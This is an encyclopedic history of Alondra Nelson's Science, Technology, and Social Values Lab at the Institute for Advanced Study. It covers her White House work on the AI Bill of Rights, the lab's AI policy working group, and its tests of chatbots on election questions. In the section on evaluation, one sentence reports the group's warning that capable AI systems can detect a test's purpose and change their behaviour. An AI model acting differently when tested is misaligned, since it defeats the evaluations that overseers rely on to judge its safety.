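# The Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab at the Institute for Advanced Study: founding and history

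## The Institute and Nelson's research there, 2019–2021

The Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab (ST&SV Lab) is a social science research group at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, New Jersey. The sociologist Alondra Nelson founded and directs the lab. Its researchers study where new science and technology help or hinder people's civil, political and social rights. According to the Institute's online biography *Alondra Nelson*, the projects under way in autumn 2026 concern the political economy of artificial intelligence (AI), the democratic governance of research, and the cumulative impact of algorithmic systems. The earliest known records of a lab under this name date from 2023, but Nelson joined the Institute in 2019 and was already working on much of the lab's subject by then.

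### The Institute and its School of Social Science

The philanthropists Louis Bamberger and Caroline Bamberger Fuld, brother and sister, founded the Institute for Advanced Study in 1930. It is not part of Princeton University. It awards no degrees and charges no tuition, and gifts and grants pay for its work. About 250 researchers visit each year, from recent PhDs to established scholars, according to the Institute's directory, *Faculty and Members 2020–2021* (2020). Most hold the title of Member and stay for one academic year. A small permanent Faculty selects the visitors. The Institute's *The Institute Letter* (2021) lists 25 Faculty across four Schools (Historical Studies, Mathematics, Natural Sciences and Social Science).

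Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study, believed that scholars would discover more if nobody asked them to be useful. The Institute still holds this view, and its *Annual Report 2019–20* describes its research as aiming at fundamental results "with no concern for immediate application."

The School of Social Science dates from 1973 and is the newest and smallest of the Institute's four schools, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Archive of the Social Science Seminar 2022-2023*. When Nelson arrived, it had two professors, Nelson and the anthropologist Didier Fassin, and in that first year it hosted 29 Members and nine Visitors. The visiting scholars take turns presenting their own work at a weekly seminar. A separate theme seminar meets about twice a month to discuss the literature on a subject the School picks each year, such as "Economy and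 Society" in 2019–20 and "Climate Crisis Politics" in 2022–23. The School now chooses about half of its scholars for the theme, and the other half do not attend the theme seminar, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *School of Social Science*.

A standing lab seems an odd fit with this calendar. The theme ends every summer and nearly all the scholars go home, while a lab keeps its name, its subject and usually some of its people. This is only an inference from how the School runs, not something the Institute has stated, and professors there did have longer projects of their own. Fassin, for example, was doing fieldwork with migrants on the border between France and Italy as part of a larger project on crises. Elsewhere at the Institute, the historian Angelos Chaniotis led a team that was digitising paper casts of Greek inscriptions, with a federal grant for three more years of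 work. So the Institute already had experience with funded groups that outlast the academic year. Such groups were less familiar in the School of Social Science, and one working on current technology policy was even further from Flexner's idea.

### The research Nelson brought

The Institute appointed Nelson to its Harold F. Linder chair from 1 July 2019. She came from Columbia University, where she had been the first dean of social science, and she was also president of the Social Science Research Council, an independent non-profit. According to the Institute's announcement, *Sociologist Alondra Nelson Joins Faculty of the School of Social Sciences*, her research is on the intersection of new science and technology with racial formation (the process by which societies make and remake racial categories) and social citizenship (the social rights, such as those to health or education, that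 let people take full part in a society).

In *Body and Soul* (2011), Nelson drew on archives and interviews to argue that the Black Panther Party was a public health movement as well as a radical political one. Its activists set up a national network of neighbourhood clinics that offered basic care, as well as screening and counselling for genetic disease. They also intervened in debates about treating violence as a medical problem and attacked theories that people of African descent were biologically inferior. In Nelson's account, the Panthers wanted more and better medicine, but disputed some of what medical researchers claimed about them.

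*The Social Life of DNA* (2016) is about a later generation's use of commercial and scientific genetics. Members of the African diaspora used genetic tests to look for their ancestral origins, then used the results in what Nelson calls "reconciliation projects", a term that covers a variety of aims. The book's subtitle mentions reparations.

Sociologists had long studied how societies construct race. In both books, Nelson added the question of how the people concerned take up the science and challenge it. This matters for what came later because it treats the governance of a technology as something in which ordinary people, as well as experts, have a stake and some influence.

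This research included computing from early on. In 2001 Nelson and Thuy Linh Tu edited *Technicolor*, a collection on how racial ideologies shaped the new information technologies of the time. In 2019 the Institute described Nelson as a leading scholar of "the sociopolitical dimensions of genetics and artificial intelligence." The support for including AI in that description is rather thin. The Institute listed Nelson's past membership of a World Economic Forum network on AI, the internet of things and trust, and of the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, which the National Science Foundation sponsored. None of the four books in the announcement is about AI, and neither was the book she was then writing. AI was a recognised interest in 2019, but Nelson's publications at length had been on genetics.

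In early 2024, the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab* (2024) described the lab as exploring "emerging scientific and technological phenomena", from genomics and AI to space exploration and public health, and their bearing on civil, political and social citizenship. The entry repeats half of the 2019 sentence almost word for word, but it omits racial formation and adds civil and political rights to the social ones. If the entry is a fair summary, the lab took over Nelson's question in a broader form. A single line in a directory is weak evidence, though, and the Institute still uses the phrase "racial formation" for Nelson's own scholarship.

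In 2019 Nelson was writing a book about the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president. It examined how OSTP officials under Barack Obama dealt with the ethical, legal and social consequences of the programmes they promoted. Nelson described the book's origin in an interview with the sociologist Amin Ghaziani, published in *Lead with Your Heart* (Ghaziani, 2024). She began in 2016, after noticing a health research programme, now called *All of Us*, that aims to put the DNA of a million Americans in a database. Officials put so much emphasis on ethical research practice when presenting the programme that she suspected they had been reading sociologists and historians of science. If so, her field had reached the people who make science policy, and she wanted to know how. She then spent three years interviewing former Obama officials.

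The book was one of several projects in Nelson's first year in Princeton. With Ann Morning and Hannah Brückner, she published a list experiment on attitudes to genetics, race and inequality. In a list experiment, people report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones, so that they can be candid about sensitive matters. She also started a collection of essays on society after the pandemic. In addition, she began to build what the Institute for Advanced Study called a new field, the "sociology of bioethics", and was gathering "a team of research collaborators" to study bioethics as a social institution. The Institute did not call this team a lab, and it mentioned neither a lab nor any AI project of Nelson's in its account of her year. The School did hold two workshops that year, with the School of Mathematics, on AI, machine learning and the social sciences.

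Nelson presented some of the Obama research on 21 September 2020, when she opened the School's weekly seminar with a talk on "Executive Authority and Technocratic Charisma", according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Social Science Seminar 2020-2021*. A December 2025 version of the Institute's *Alondra Nelson* describes her as still working on the book, which had been extended to cover the Biden years.

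### The "Science and the State" seminar

The theme for 2020–21 came from this research. Nelson convened "Science and the State" with Charis Thompson, then a professor of sociology at the London School of Economics, and Fassin collaborated. *Science and the State* (Nelson, Thompson and colleagues, 2023), the introduction to the resulting journal issue, describes a group of seventeen scholars from four continents, in fields from philosophy to geography. That is half of the 34 Members, Visitors and visiting faculty listed in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Scholars 2020-21*, which fits the School's usual practice. The group met for two hours on alternate Tuesdays, always online because of the pandemic. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Science and the State Theme Seminar* lists fourteen dates, from 6 October 2020 to a full-day session on 4 May 2021.

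The seminar questioned the view, which the sociologist Robert K. Merton defended in 1942, that good science and democracy rest on similar values, including openness to people of any background and organised scepticism towards every claim. On this view, the two flourish together, and a threat to one threatens both. Nelson and colleagues think the idea has survived many counterexamples, perhaps especially among scientists and policymakers. They wanted to know what happens to it when one looks beyond a single nation, or starts from the people whom scientists and governments are most likely to harm or neglect.

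The conveners had set out a more concrete programme beforehand in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Science and the State*. They asked how much the joint growth of states and sciences varies from country to country, what is left for a government to do where people expect private firms to innovate, and what oversight across borders gene editing and climate change require. They also asked what follows when officials justify a policy as "evidence-based", or set up "nudge units" to steer citizens' behaviour with small changes in how they present choices. AI is not among their examples, although Thompson's book project for the year dealt with AI as well as genome editing.

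On 16 January 2021, when the theme group had met six times and had eight meetings left, President-elect Joe Biden introduced Nelson as his choice for a senior post at OSTP, the office she had been studying. She took what FYI, a science policy news service, later described as a two-year leave from the Institute. It is not quite certain who led the group's seminar in the spring, because the Institute credits Nelson and Thompson with the year as a whole and its schedule lists no chair for individual meetings. Thompson most likely did. The School listed its other visiting professor, David Owen, as present for the first term only and put no such limit on Thompson, who also gave the weekly seminar on 25 January, the day before the theme group met again. Fassin, the permanent professor who had helped with the programme, may well have shared the work.

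The seminar's main published result was a special issue of the journal *Public Culture*, dated September 2023. Five of the former Members edited it: Sonja van Wichelen, Joy Rohde, Diana Graizbord, Christo Sims and Joshua Barkan. Nelson and Thompson wrote the introduction with them, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *IAS Scholars Join Forces for "Science and the State" Special Issue*. Thompson also contributed an article, but Nelson, who had spent the intervening two years in government, did not.

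Nelson and colleagues draw three arguments from the fourteen articles. One is that "the state" consists of many agencies, experts, civil servants and politicians who often want different things, rather than a single actor, and that private bodies do some of its work. Graizbord's study of the Mexican council that evaluates social policy illustrates this. Poverty figures are highly contentious in Mexican politics, and the council came under attack from the top of the government. Its experts responded in part by letting others replicate their results. Replication served as proof that the data were sound, and it also built a network of academics and officials with a reason to defend the council.

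Another argument is that science works differently in different states, and in different parts of the same state. Emmanuel Henry compared how regulators in the United States and France deal with toxic exposure. He found that the regulatory process lets companies use gaps in knowledge to turn an exposure into a "nonproblem", even where nobody is corrupt, whereas scholars usually blame industry for ignorance about such hazards.

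The remaining argument concerns the social sciences, which developed partly as a way for governments to define and manage populations. In these fields, weak knowledge repeatedly has strong political effects. Florence Jany-Catrice and her coauthors studied deaths in French nursing homes early in the pandemic. Years of disinvestment had left the public institutions there fragile, as were the figures they produced, yet the effort to count still helped to centralise the public health agencies. Magdalena Małecka makes a similar case against nudges, arguing that they have only a thin link to the findings of behavioural science. Other critics tend to attack nudges as technocratic.

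These are case studies, many of which grew from projects the Members brought with them. They are enough to show that good science and good government don't always go together, but not how often one occurs without the other. The authors also seem aware that simple debunking would be inadequate. They write that meeting in a pandemic made them "rethink easy critiques of scientific knowledge and state power."

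The issue's discussion of computing comes mainly from two Members. Rohde wrote about the Cold War, when American foreign policy experts built databases and computer simulations of international politics. Rohde argues that their anxieties about the period led them to value correlation over causes, and managing a problem over understanding it. Enthusiasts for big data and machine learning now present much the same preference as a strength.

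Jacob Foster, a computational sociologist, wrote the article that deals most directly with AI. Foster borrows from the political scientist James Scott, who criticised modern institutions for suppressing local knowledge and practice. Foster argues that today's AI has the same fault because its datasets and models impose a "thin", universal set of meanings on the world from above. Foster proposes a "thick" AI that works with local ways of speaking and many objectives at once, and that prompts political arguments that current systems tend to bypass.

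## White House service and the first records of the lab, 2021–2023

Nelson's research on Obama's science officials led her into government. Some of the people she had interviewed were working on the 2020 presidential campaign, and they invited her to join its science policy committee once Joe Biden and Kamala Harris were on the ticket. She told Ghaziani not to read too much into the invitation, because the committee was part of a larger one of about 5,000 people. She and another sociologist, Rashawn Ray, co-chaired the subcommittee on the social and behavioural sciences. In November 2020 the transition team asked her to interview for a deputy director's post at OSTP.

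She agreed partly as an ethnographer. Her book had relied on interviews and archives until then, and this was a chance to watch from the inside how a new administration picks its science staff. She didn't expect to get the job, and told her partner that OSTP did not hire sociologists. The offer came as she was about to do another interview.

Nelson attributes her appointment to the contacts she had made through the book and to the timing. Biden was taking office in a pandemic, when many Americans distrusted vaccines, medicine and the government, and social scientists could help explain why. She gave this account four years later, and the transition team may have had other reasons, but the job title is consistent with it. The post had traditionally been deputy director for science, and the new administration made it deputy director for science and society. Nelson was the first to hold the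 new title, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's 2021–22 directory.

OSTP's director, Eric Lander, resigned in February 2022, and Biden split the job between Nelson and Francis Collins until the Senate could confirm a successor. Nelson took on the director's duties and kept her existing post, while Collins became acting science adviser to the president, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Alondra Nelson Appointed to Perform Duties of OSTP Director*. Nelson led the office from 18 February to 3 October 2022, when Arati Prabhakar succeeded her, according to Wikipedia's biography of Nelson. She was the first Black person and the first woman of colour to lead OSTP, according to FedScoop's *White House OSTP chief Alondra Nelson to step down*.

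While there, she also oversaw a task force on scientific integrity and issued guidance that federal agencies should make publicly funded research free to read on publication. Her team looked for ways to open scientific careers to more people, such as adapting fellowships for researchers who care for relatives.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022, the day after Nelson stopped leading the office. It applies to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, their opportunities or their access to essential services. The drafters defined its scope by a system's effects and not by the technology inside, so a simple formula for scoring welfare claims can fall under it as easily as a neural network. They set out five principles:

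- Safe and effective systems: developers should consult the people a system will affect, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. They should be prepared to withdraw it, or not to release it at all.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: a system should not treat people unjustifiably worse because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability, and its designers should test for such disparities.
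- Data privacy: a system should collect only the data it needs, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to a decision about them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put an error right.

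Drafting the Blueprint took about a year. Lander and Nelson proposed a bill of rights for AI in *Wired* in October 2021, and OSTP then sought views through public panels, meetings with interested groups and a formal request for information on biometric technologies. Nelson led the team that wrote the text, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Alondra Nelson to Conclude Distinguished Term at White House*. In its 2026 biography of her, the Institute calls her the Blueprint's "architect", which is compatible with the earlier description but gives less of the credit to the team.

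The Blueprint states that it is non-binding, is not government policy, and does not change any statute or regulation. Someone whose bank refused to explain an automated decision could not sue under it, and would have to find an existing law that the bank had broken. The title therefore suggests more than the document could deliver. OSTP could hardly have gone further by itself, because it advises the president and coordinates federal science, and new legal rights of this kind would need legislation.

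The Blueprint could have an effect only if other bodies adopted its principles. In a December 2025 version of Nelson's biography, the Institute for Advanced Study called it a cornerstone of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump had revoked in January 2025. In the 2026 version, the Institute omits the order and instead credits the principles with informing state laws, international agreements and institutions' own AI policies. The Institute gives no examples and has an interest in its professor's reputation, so its claims are weak evidence of how much the Blueprint changed.

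The change is easier to see in Nelson's own work. Her long publications before she went to Washington were on genetics and medicine, but by the time she left on 10 February 2023, about ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, she was known for AI policy. As she left, she said that the field moved very quickly and that the government could not stay on the sidelines.

### The return and the "Platform" seminar

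The Institute's announcement of Nelson's return contained one concrete plan, a theme seminar called "Platform" for 2023–24. She led it with two visiting professors from the University of Michigan, Lisa Nakamura and Christian Sandvig. The conveners defined a platform as an infrastructure that enables some actions and constrains others, and that may be a biomedical technology or even the foundation of a political ideology. Town Topics (2023), a Princeton newspaper, described the subject more narrowly as the growing size and power of digital services and websites.

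The Institute for Advanced Study's *Archive of the Social Science Seminar 2023-2024* records the group's questions, which were mostly about power. The group asked whose history survives if people and institutions now keep their records on platforms, and what it reveals about a platform's power when its owners exclude a person or a country. It also asked how the dominance of private platforms produces inequality, and whether that dominance should make people reconsider public infrastructure.

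The School's weekly seminar opened on 26 September 2023 with a talk called "Platform Society". Nelson almost certainly gave it, since it matches the research programme described under her name in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Social Science Scholars 2023-2024*. The speaker argued that early scholars had dismissed "the platform" as marketing language and later ones had studied platforms one at a time, particularly social media, but neither group had produced a social theory of what platforms have in common. The speaker drew on biomedicine, social media and AI to suggest that platforms in all three reorganise and consolidate knowledge, markets and labour.

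About half of the year's 26 weekly talks dealt with platforms in some form, the School's usual balance between the theme and other topics. Kriti Kapila spoke on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme, which had reached 1.4 billion enrolments. Kapila argued that enrolment has become compulsory in practice, although the law is ambiguous, and that the scheme is changing the relation between the state and its citizens. Julia Ticona studied childcare websites such as Care.com, and argued that they discipline workers by controlling how reputations form and spread, even though they don't tell nannies what to do. Moira Weigel studied the outside traders who sell more than 60 per cent of what people buy on Amazon.com, and argued that they are central to the platform, though shoppers hardly notice them.

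AI was only a small part of the School's programme. "Platform Society" used it as one of three examples, and only one talk had machine learning in its title. The theme seminar group ended with "five theses on the gravity of platforms", about how platforms attract and repel social action at the same time. Nelson's policy work in these months was mainly about AI, but the School's programme covered a much wider range of technologies. The seminar is therefore unlikely to be the origin of the lab, although the two shared a leader and probably some ideas.

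The archive also lists two postdoctoral research associates for the year, Marc Aidinoff and Christine Custis. The School's directory links Aidinoff directly to Nelson. Custis is not in that directory, so she may have arrived after the School compiled it. Research associates are closer to lab staff than Members are, but the School did not use the word "lab" for them in either document.

### Dating the lab

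The Institute now calls Nelson the lab's "founding director" and adds that she has been on the faculty since 2019. That year refers only to her faculty appointment, not to the lab's founding. In its December 2025 biography, the Institute wrote only that Nelson "leads" the lab. In *Professor Alondra Nelson*, the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI writes that she founded the lab at the Institute for Advanced Study but gives no year.

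The records from 2019 to 2022 do not support the earlier date. The Institute had no name for the group of bioethics collaborators Nelson was gathering in her first year. Its September 2020 directory listed her books and the Obama project but no lab. That same month, the Knight Foundation (2020) introduced her on its podcast as president of the Social Science Research Council and a scholar at the Institute. Neither the Institute's next directory nor the School's section of its *Faculty and Members 2022–2023*, which was current in October 2022, mentions a lab.

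A lab could have existed in 2020 without appearing in a short biography. By September 2024 the lab certainly existed, yet the Institute for Advanced Study's directory still left it out of Nelson's own entry and mentioned it only under Custis, as the host of a working group on AI policy. The lab's absence from the announcement of Nelson's return is harder to explain. The Institute described her plans for the coming year there in some detail, and a lab that was about to reopen would have been an obvious thing to include.

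The first positive evidence of the lab dates from two months after Nelson's return, and it is not very firm. The earliest item on the lab's page in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* is an article by Nelson on AI policy, which the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published on 11 April 2023. The list runs to 30 October 2024, so someone compiled or updated it at least eighteen months after that article. The selection was broad, and included the special issue that came out of the 2020–21 "Science and the State" seminar, whose five editors were former Members from other universities. An item's presence on the list therefore doesn't show that a lab existed when the author wrote it. The starting date is still informative, because whoever made the list chose to begin after Nelson's return and not in 2019.

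A paper dated 12 June 2023, the AI working group's response to a government request for comment, reportedly carries the lab's web address. If the address was in the original file, the lab had a name and a website within four months of Nelson's return. But the Institute may have reformatted the file later and added the address in a new cover or footer. An archived copy from that summer would show whether the address was in the original.

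The first securely dated record of the lab is its entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, which the editors added on 28 February 2024 and last changed on 19 March. They listed the lab as active, with the AI Democracy Projects as its one project. That collaboration had published its first findings on AI and elections the day before the entry was added, which is probably why the editors noticed the lab then. The lab was therefore founded by February 2024 at the latest, and probably some months earlier. Together, the records suggest that Nelson set up the lab under this name in the year after she left the White House, perhaps by the summer of 2023, though an informal group with another name could have come first.

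There is no record that the lab paused while Nelson was in government, or that it had any earlier activity to pause. The Institute did record a break in her own work there, describing her in October 2022 as "on public service leave", though the School still named her as a collaborator on its themes for 2021–22 and 2022–23. The nearest thing to a forerunner of the lab is the bioethics team, which the Institute did not mention in its later directory entries for Nelson.

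The entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide is also the earliest known statement of the lab's aims. It describes the lab's interest in how subjects including "genomics, artificial intelligence, space exploration, and public health" bear on the "fulfillment of civil, political, and social citizenship". A shortened, undated version of the same sentence appears in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Opinion*, so the wording is very probably the lab's own rather than an editor's summary.

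The three kinds of citizenship come from the British sociologist T. H. Marshall, who distinguished them in 1950. Nelson may have added the civil and political kinds to the social one because of her two years in government, which included work on a document about rights, or she may simply have written out Marshall's scheme in full. Of the four fields, she had covered genomics and public health in her books, and AI had become her main policy subject at OSTP. Space exploration is more surprising, since none of her books is about it. It is also absent from the lab's publication list, where 16 of the 18 items up to October 2024 are about AI.

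## The first AI projects: policy advice and election tests, 2023–2024

Six of the 16 AI items on the lab's publication list come from two projects. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which the Institute convened in 2023, wrote three papers advising governments. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Nelson and the journalist Julia Angwin, published three reports on how AI models answer questions about elections. Much of the group's advice was about letting outsiders test AI systems, and the election reports came from testing of that kind.

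### The working group and its first meeting

The Institute for Advanced Study's *AI Policy and Governance Working Group* lists 37 members. Dorothy Chou and William Isaac worked at Google DeepMind, and Deep Ganguli worked at Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the advice covered. Helen Toner and Marietje Schaake came from university policy centres at Georgetown and Stanford. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, like Nelson, had worked in the White House. All of them took part in a personal capacity, so their signatures did not commit their employers.

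The first paper had 21 signatories, the second 17 and the third 23. Only eight people, including Nelson, signed all three, and two of the listed members signed none. The papers therefore did not necessarily have the support of the whole group.

The group also held public events, and each paper followed one of them within two weeks. At least one event seems to have informed the advice. On 20 September 2023, Nelson led a discussion of global governance at the New York Public Library with the journalist Maria Ressa, the Nigerian minister Olatunbosun Tijani, the law professor Tim Wu and the former US ambassador Karen Kornbluh. Ten days later, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group thanked all four for their insights in its *Recommendations to the United Nations on Global AI Governance* (2023).

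The first event, "Steering AI for the Public Good", took place at the Institute on 6 June 2023. Nelson questioned Isaac, Friedler, Miranda Bogen and Brian Christian, who wrote a book on the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want). The organisers wrote in an advance notice, published in the Social Science Research Council's *Steering AI for the Public Good* (2023), that plans for responsible use must be part of an AI tool's development, not an afterthought.

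An attendee's rough notes, *2023-06-06 at IAS* (2023), record fragments of the discussion and may contain mistakes. Nelson apparently spoke of "thick alignment" in the manner of Clifford Geertz, the anthropologist who was the School of Social Science's first professor. Geertz called a description "thick" if it included what people's actions mean to them. Foster had drawn the same contrast between thin and thick AI in his article for the "Science and the State" issue.

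Developers can now train a model on people's approval or disapproval of its answers, without writing their values down, and this works surprisingly well. But according to the notes, Christian made the related criticism that current methods assume an average set of values and treat disagreement as noise. Friedler pointed out that systems other than language models got less attention but probably affected people more at the time. She wanted agencies that knew each sector, such as the Department of Labor, to write the rules for it. Isaac argued for independent evaluation and the access needed to do it.

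The panellists were in Princeton for a meeting of the working group, in which Google DeepMind had some part. In *The Changing Landscape of AI*, an undated review of its policy discussions in 2023, Google DeepMind describes working with outside organisations to "co-design and deliver" nine roundtables, including the group's June roundtable at the Institute. The company does not specify what it contributed and is not among the lab's current funders.

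This involvement could have softened the advice the group was about to give the government on how to oversee such companies. But the group asked the government to make developers open some of their systems to outside auditors, which few companies would have requested for themselves.

### Evaluation, access and disclosure

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group sent its first paper to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, on 12 June 2023. NTIA had asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. The paper, *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Policy for AI* (2023), starts from the premise that AI systems are not trustworthy by nature, and that the companies that build and use them must show they are safe and effective or face consequences.

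The group wanted all developers, and all organisations that deploy AI, to evaluate their systems before and after release. Capability evaluations should cover a system's average performance and the most it could do. Because a model may have abilities it does not normally display, evaluators might need to train it a little further to reveal them. Robustness evaluations should test whether the system still behaves acceptably in the worst case, or for groups of people on whom it has poor data. Evaluators should also try to predict a system's effects on people, then check the actual effects.

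The group wrote that evaluations could not yet give credible assurance in many settings, especially because highly capable systems were increasingly able to detect a test's purpose and change their behaviour. It therefore asked the government to support better methods through research funding and its purchasing.

Outside evaluators also need access to the systems they test. For systems in high-stakes areas, the group wanted the government to require developers to provide it, usually through a controlled interface that shows an auditor only some components. Auditors of more sensitive risks or more powerful models might need special credentials to see more. For other systems, the group preferred incentives such as tax breaks. It also suggested that agencies hire an independent evaluator when they buy an AI system, and that an oversight board check auditors' qualifications, as such a board does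 in finance.

Contracts can hinder AI audits as much as technology can. AI companies often include "no audit" clauses in their terms of use, so a researcher who checks whether a chatbot gives worse advice to some groups of people may breach the contract, even if the work is careful. The group urged the government to scrutinise these clauses but did not propose banning them. One reason for caution is that an auditor may work for a competitor and have commercial motives as well as safety concerns.

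The group's other legal proposal was a narrow "safe harbour", a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Researchers who audit a system in good faith would not have to fear undue liability or retaliation. Companies that cooperate would also be protected, but only if they were willing to correct the problems the audit found. The group compared this to provisions in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. The paper puts the safe harbour under disclosure in its summary and under access in its body, and both make sense because a researcher may need protection to run a test and to report the result.

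The group asked for standard documents describing how a model works and what it is for, so that people can compare systems. It said developers should disclose the methods, results and limitations of their evaluations, and the energy their systems use. It also said that the government might set up a central registry of audits, and that companies should respond within a reasonable time when a researcher reports a fault.

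NTIA (2024) published its own conclusions on 27 March 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* makes eight recommendations, drafted for the agency by Goodman (2024), that overlap with much of this advice. They include guidelines for audits and auditors, standard disclosures, more research on testing, and conditions for federal contractors. The report also recommends that agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where necessary, and that the government keep registries of AI incidents and audits. None of the eight proposes a safe harbour for auditors or a review of "no audit" clauses, although one covers how liability rules should apply to AI in general.

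The overlap is poor evidence of the group's influence, because the group had probably joined a consensus, at least on the main points. NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organisations or people writing in an institutional role. Goodman lists independent evaluation, access for evaluators and a larger federal role among the points on which commenters largely agreed. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) also counts workers and unions among those who need appropriate access, while the group had written mainly about qualified researchers and auditors.

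### Present harms and uncertain risks

The group formed during a public argument about which dangers of AI should take priority. A few weeks before its first paper, leading AI researchers and company heads signed a statement that cited the risk of human extinction. That June, Nelson and Venkatasubramanian joined more than 150 academics and policy specialists in signing a "Statement on AI Harms and Policy" from a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

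Members of the AI Policy and Governance Working Group agreed that present harms and uncertain future risks both needed the government's urgent attention. They listed bias, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and misuse together as things to test for. They also reproduced a table from a paper on evaluating models for extreme risks, co-written by Ben Garfinkel, a member of the group.

The wording of this agreement changed over time. In June 2023 the AI Policy and Governance Working Group called the present harms "unattended to" and the future ones "uncertain". By September it was instead calling the risks on the horizon "neglected", and by March 2024 it had dropped both adjectives. This may only have been editing, but the membership had moved in the same direction. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, signed the September paper, and he and Dan Hendrycks,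 the director of the Center for AI Safety, both signed the March one.

Nelson also addressed who should define safety. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, she and the philosopher Seth Lazar published an editorial, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", in *Science* on 13 July 2023. One could ask the same question of the working group, which consisted of experts. Its members seem to have been aware of the problem, because they advised the UN to seek "meaningful input from those most affected" by AI.

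People can agree that both kinds of danger are urgent and still struggle to decide what to do when the two compete. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility could object that the group gives it no priority over harms that are bad but recoverable, and a researcher who studies discrimination could reply that speculative risks will take up most of officials' limited time. The group's June proposals largely avoid this conflict because the same audit powers are useful for both kinds of danger. An inspector with access to a model can test it for racial bias and also check whether it helps users with weapons.

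### Advice to the United Nations

On 30 September 2023, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group responded to a call for papers on global AI governance from the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy. Its main advice was to be slow to create a new institution. It argued that no single body could solve the problem and that building one of global scale takes a long time. International organisations had been writing AI principles for nearly a decade but lacked practical steps to apply them. The group wanted the UN to begin by reviewing which existing bodies could take on more. Anyone who then proposed a new body should be able to name the gap it would fill.

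It also recommended "policy interoperability", meaning that countries keep their own rules but make them compatible enough to recognise one another's. Some free trade agreements already do this when each side accepts the other's technical assessments. The group's most concrete model was the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets minimum safety standards for aviation and audits states' compliance. A country could decide what counts as fair or safe in its own circumstances, as long as it met a common core of commitments.

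The aviation comparison is helpful, but it may make the task look easier than it is. Governments mostly agree on what a plane crash is and want to avoid one, whereas the group expected them to differ on fairness and responsibility. The group gave particular weight to countries in the Global South, where most people live. It wanted rules that reflect those countries' needs and investment in their skills and infrastructure.

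### Open models

The group had the most difficulty agreeing about the release of open models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Publishing them lets researchers examine a model closely and lets small companies build on it, which appeals to people who worry about the power of a few large firms. But the developer then cannot withdraw the model or monitor its use if a serious danger is discovered.

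In its first paper, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group left the question of openness for a broader discussion, but warned that security might require limiting access to trusted people. When NTIA asked for comments on open models, the group favoured openness more clearly in its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Open Foundation AI* (27 March 2024). It opposed wholesale restrictions and asked for a "policy bias towards openness" with "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and tests before release, in proportion to the risk.

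The group mainly argued that open and closed release are two ends of a spectrum. A developer can release a model in stages or provide structured access, in which outsiders study or even retrain a model on the developer's platform without being able to download it. The group wanted officials to try such arrangements in voluntary pilots. It conceded that these might be slow, and that nobody had settled who would pay for them or who would be liable.

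The group also criticised the way the government decided which models deserved extra scrutiny. It separated a threshold into four parts:

- the construct, or what the regulator cares about, such as computing power or effect on society;
- the metric, such as the number of calculations used in training;
- the value that triggers a response, such as 10^26 calculations;
- the response, such as a duty to disclose information.

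Biden's 2023 executive order set a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. The group accepted that this might identify some very capable models but argued that computing power is an incomplete measure of danger. Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, took far less computing to train than many leading language models, yet it also carried risks. More efficient training methods would make the threshold even less useful. The group suggested adding measures of performance and of how widely people use a model. It also told the government to state more clearly which threats it had in mind, since a threshold is difficult to choose without knowing them.

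Its other practical proposal was a shared catalogue of known faults in AI models, based on the one cybersecurity uses for weaknesses in software. A developer could use it to learn of a fault in another company's model and check its own for the same one.

The request drew 332 comments, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. On 30 July 2024 NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the weights of models then available. It wanted officials to collect and evaluate evidence, and to keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. This advice agrees with the group's opposition to wholesale restrictions but matches precautionary friction less closely, because the group wanted some of the checking done before release, when a developer can still change course, while NTIA mainly proposed monitoring the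 models and responding.

### The election tests

The AI Democracy Projects published their first results on 27 February 2024, a week before the Super Tuesday primaries. Angwin, Nelson and Rina Palta wrote the main report, "Seeking Reliable Election Information? Don't Trust AI". According to the Institute for Advanced Study, they published their method separately the same day, in "How We Tested Leading AI Models' Performance on Election Queries". The working group had asked for this kind of openness in June 2023. Publishing the method lets developers dispute it in detail and other researchers repeat the test on newer models.

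Elections suited a lab interested in political as well as social citizenship. A voter who gets the wrong deadline or polling place from a chatbot may lose the chance to vote, and a correction after the election would not help. The subject was also practical for a small group, because researchers can question a public chatbot without the special access that the working group wanted for deeper audits. A "no audit" clause could still cause them trouble.

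On 30 October 2024, six days before the presidential election, the AI Democracy Projects published a follow-up, "AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish". It concerned robustness as the working group used the term, since a model that is adequate for most users can still fail people who speak another language.

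## People, money and projects since 2024

After the Spanish-language election report of October 2024, the lab's main work moved away from testing AI models. Its later projects deal with digital inequality, the minerals in computer hardware, the futures that technology investors describe, and how the United States governs research.

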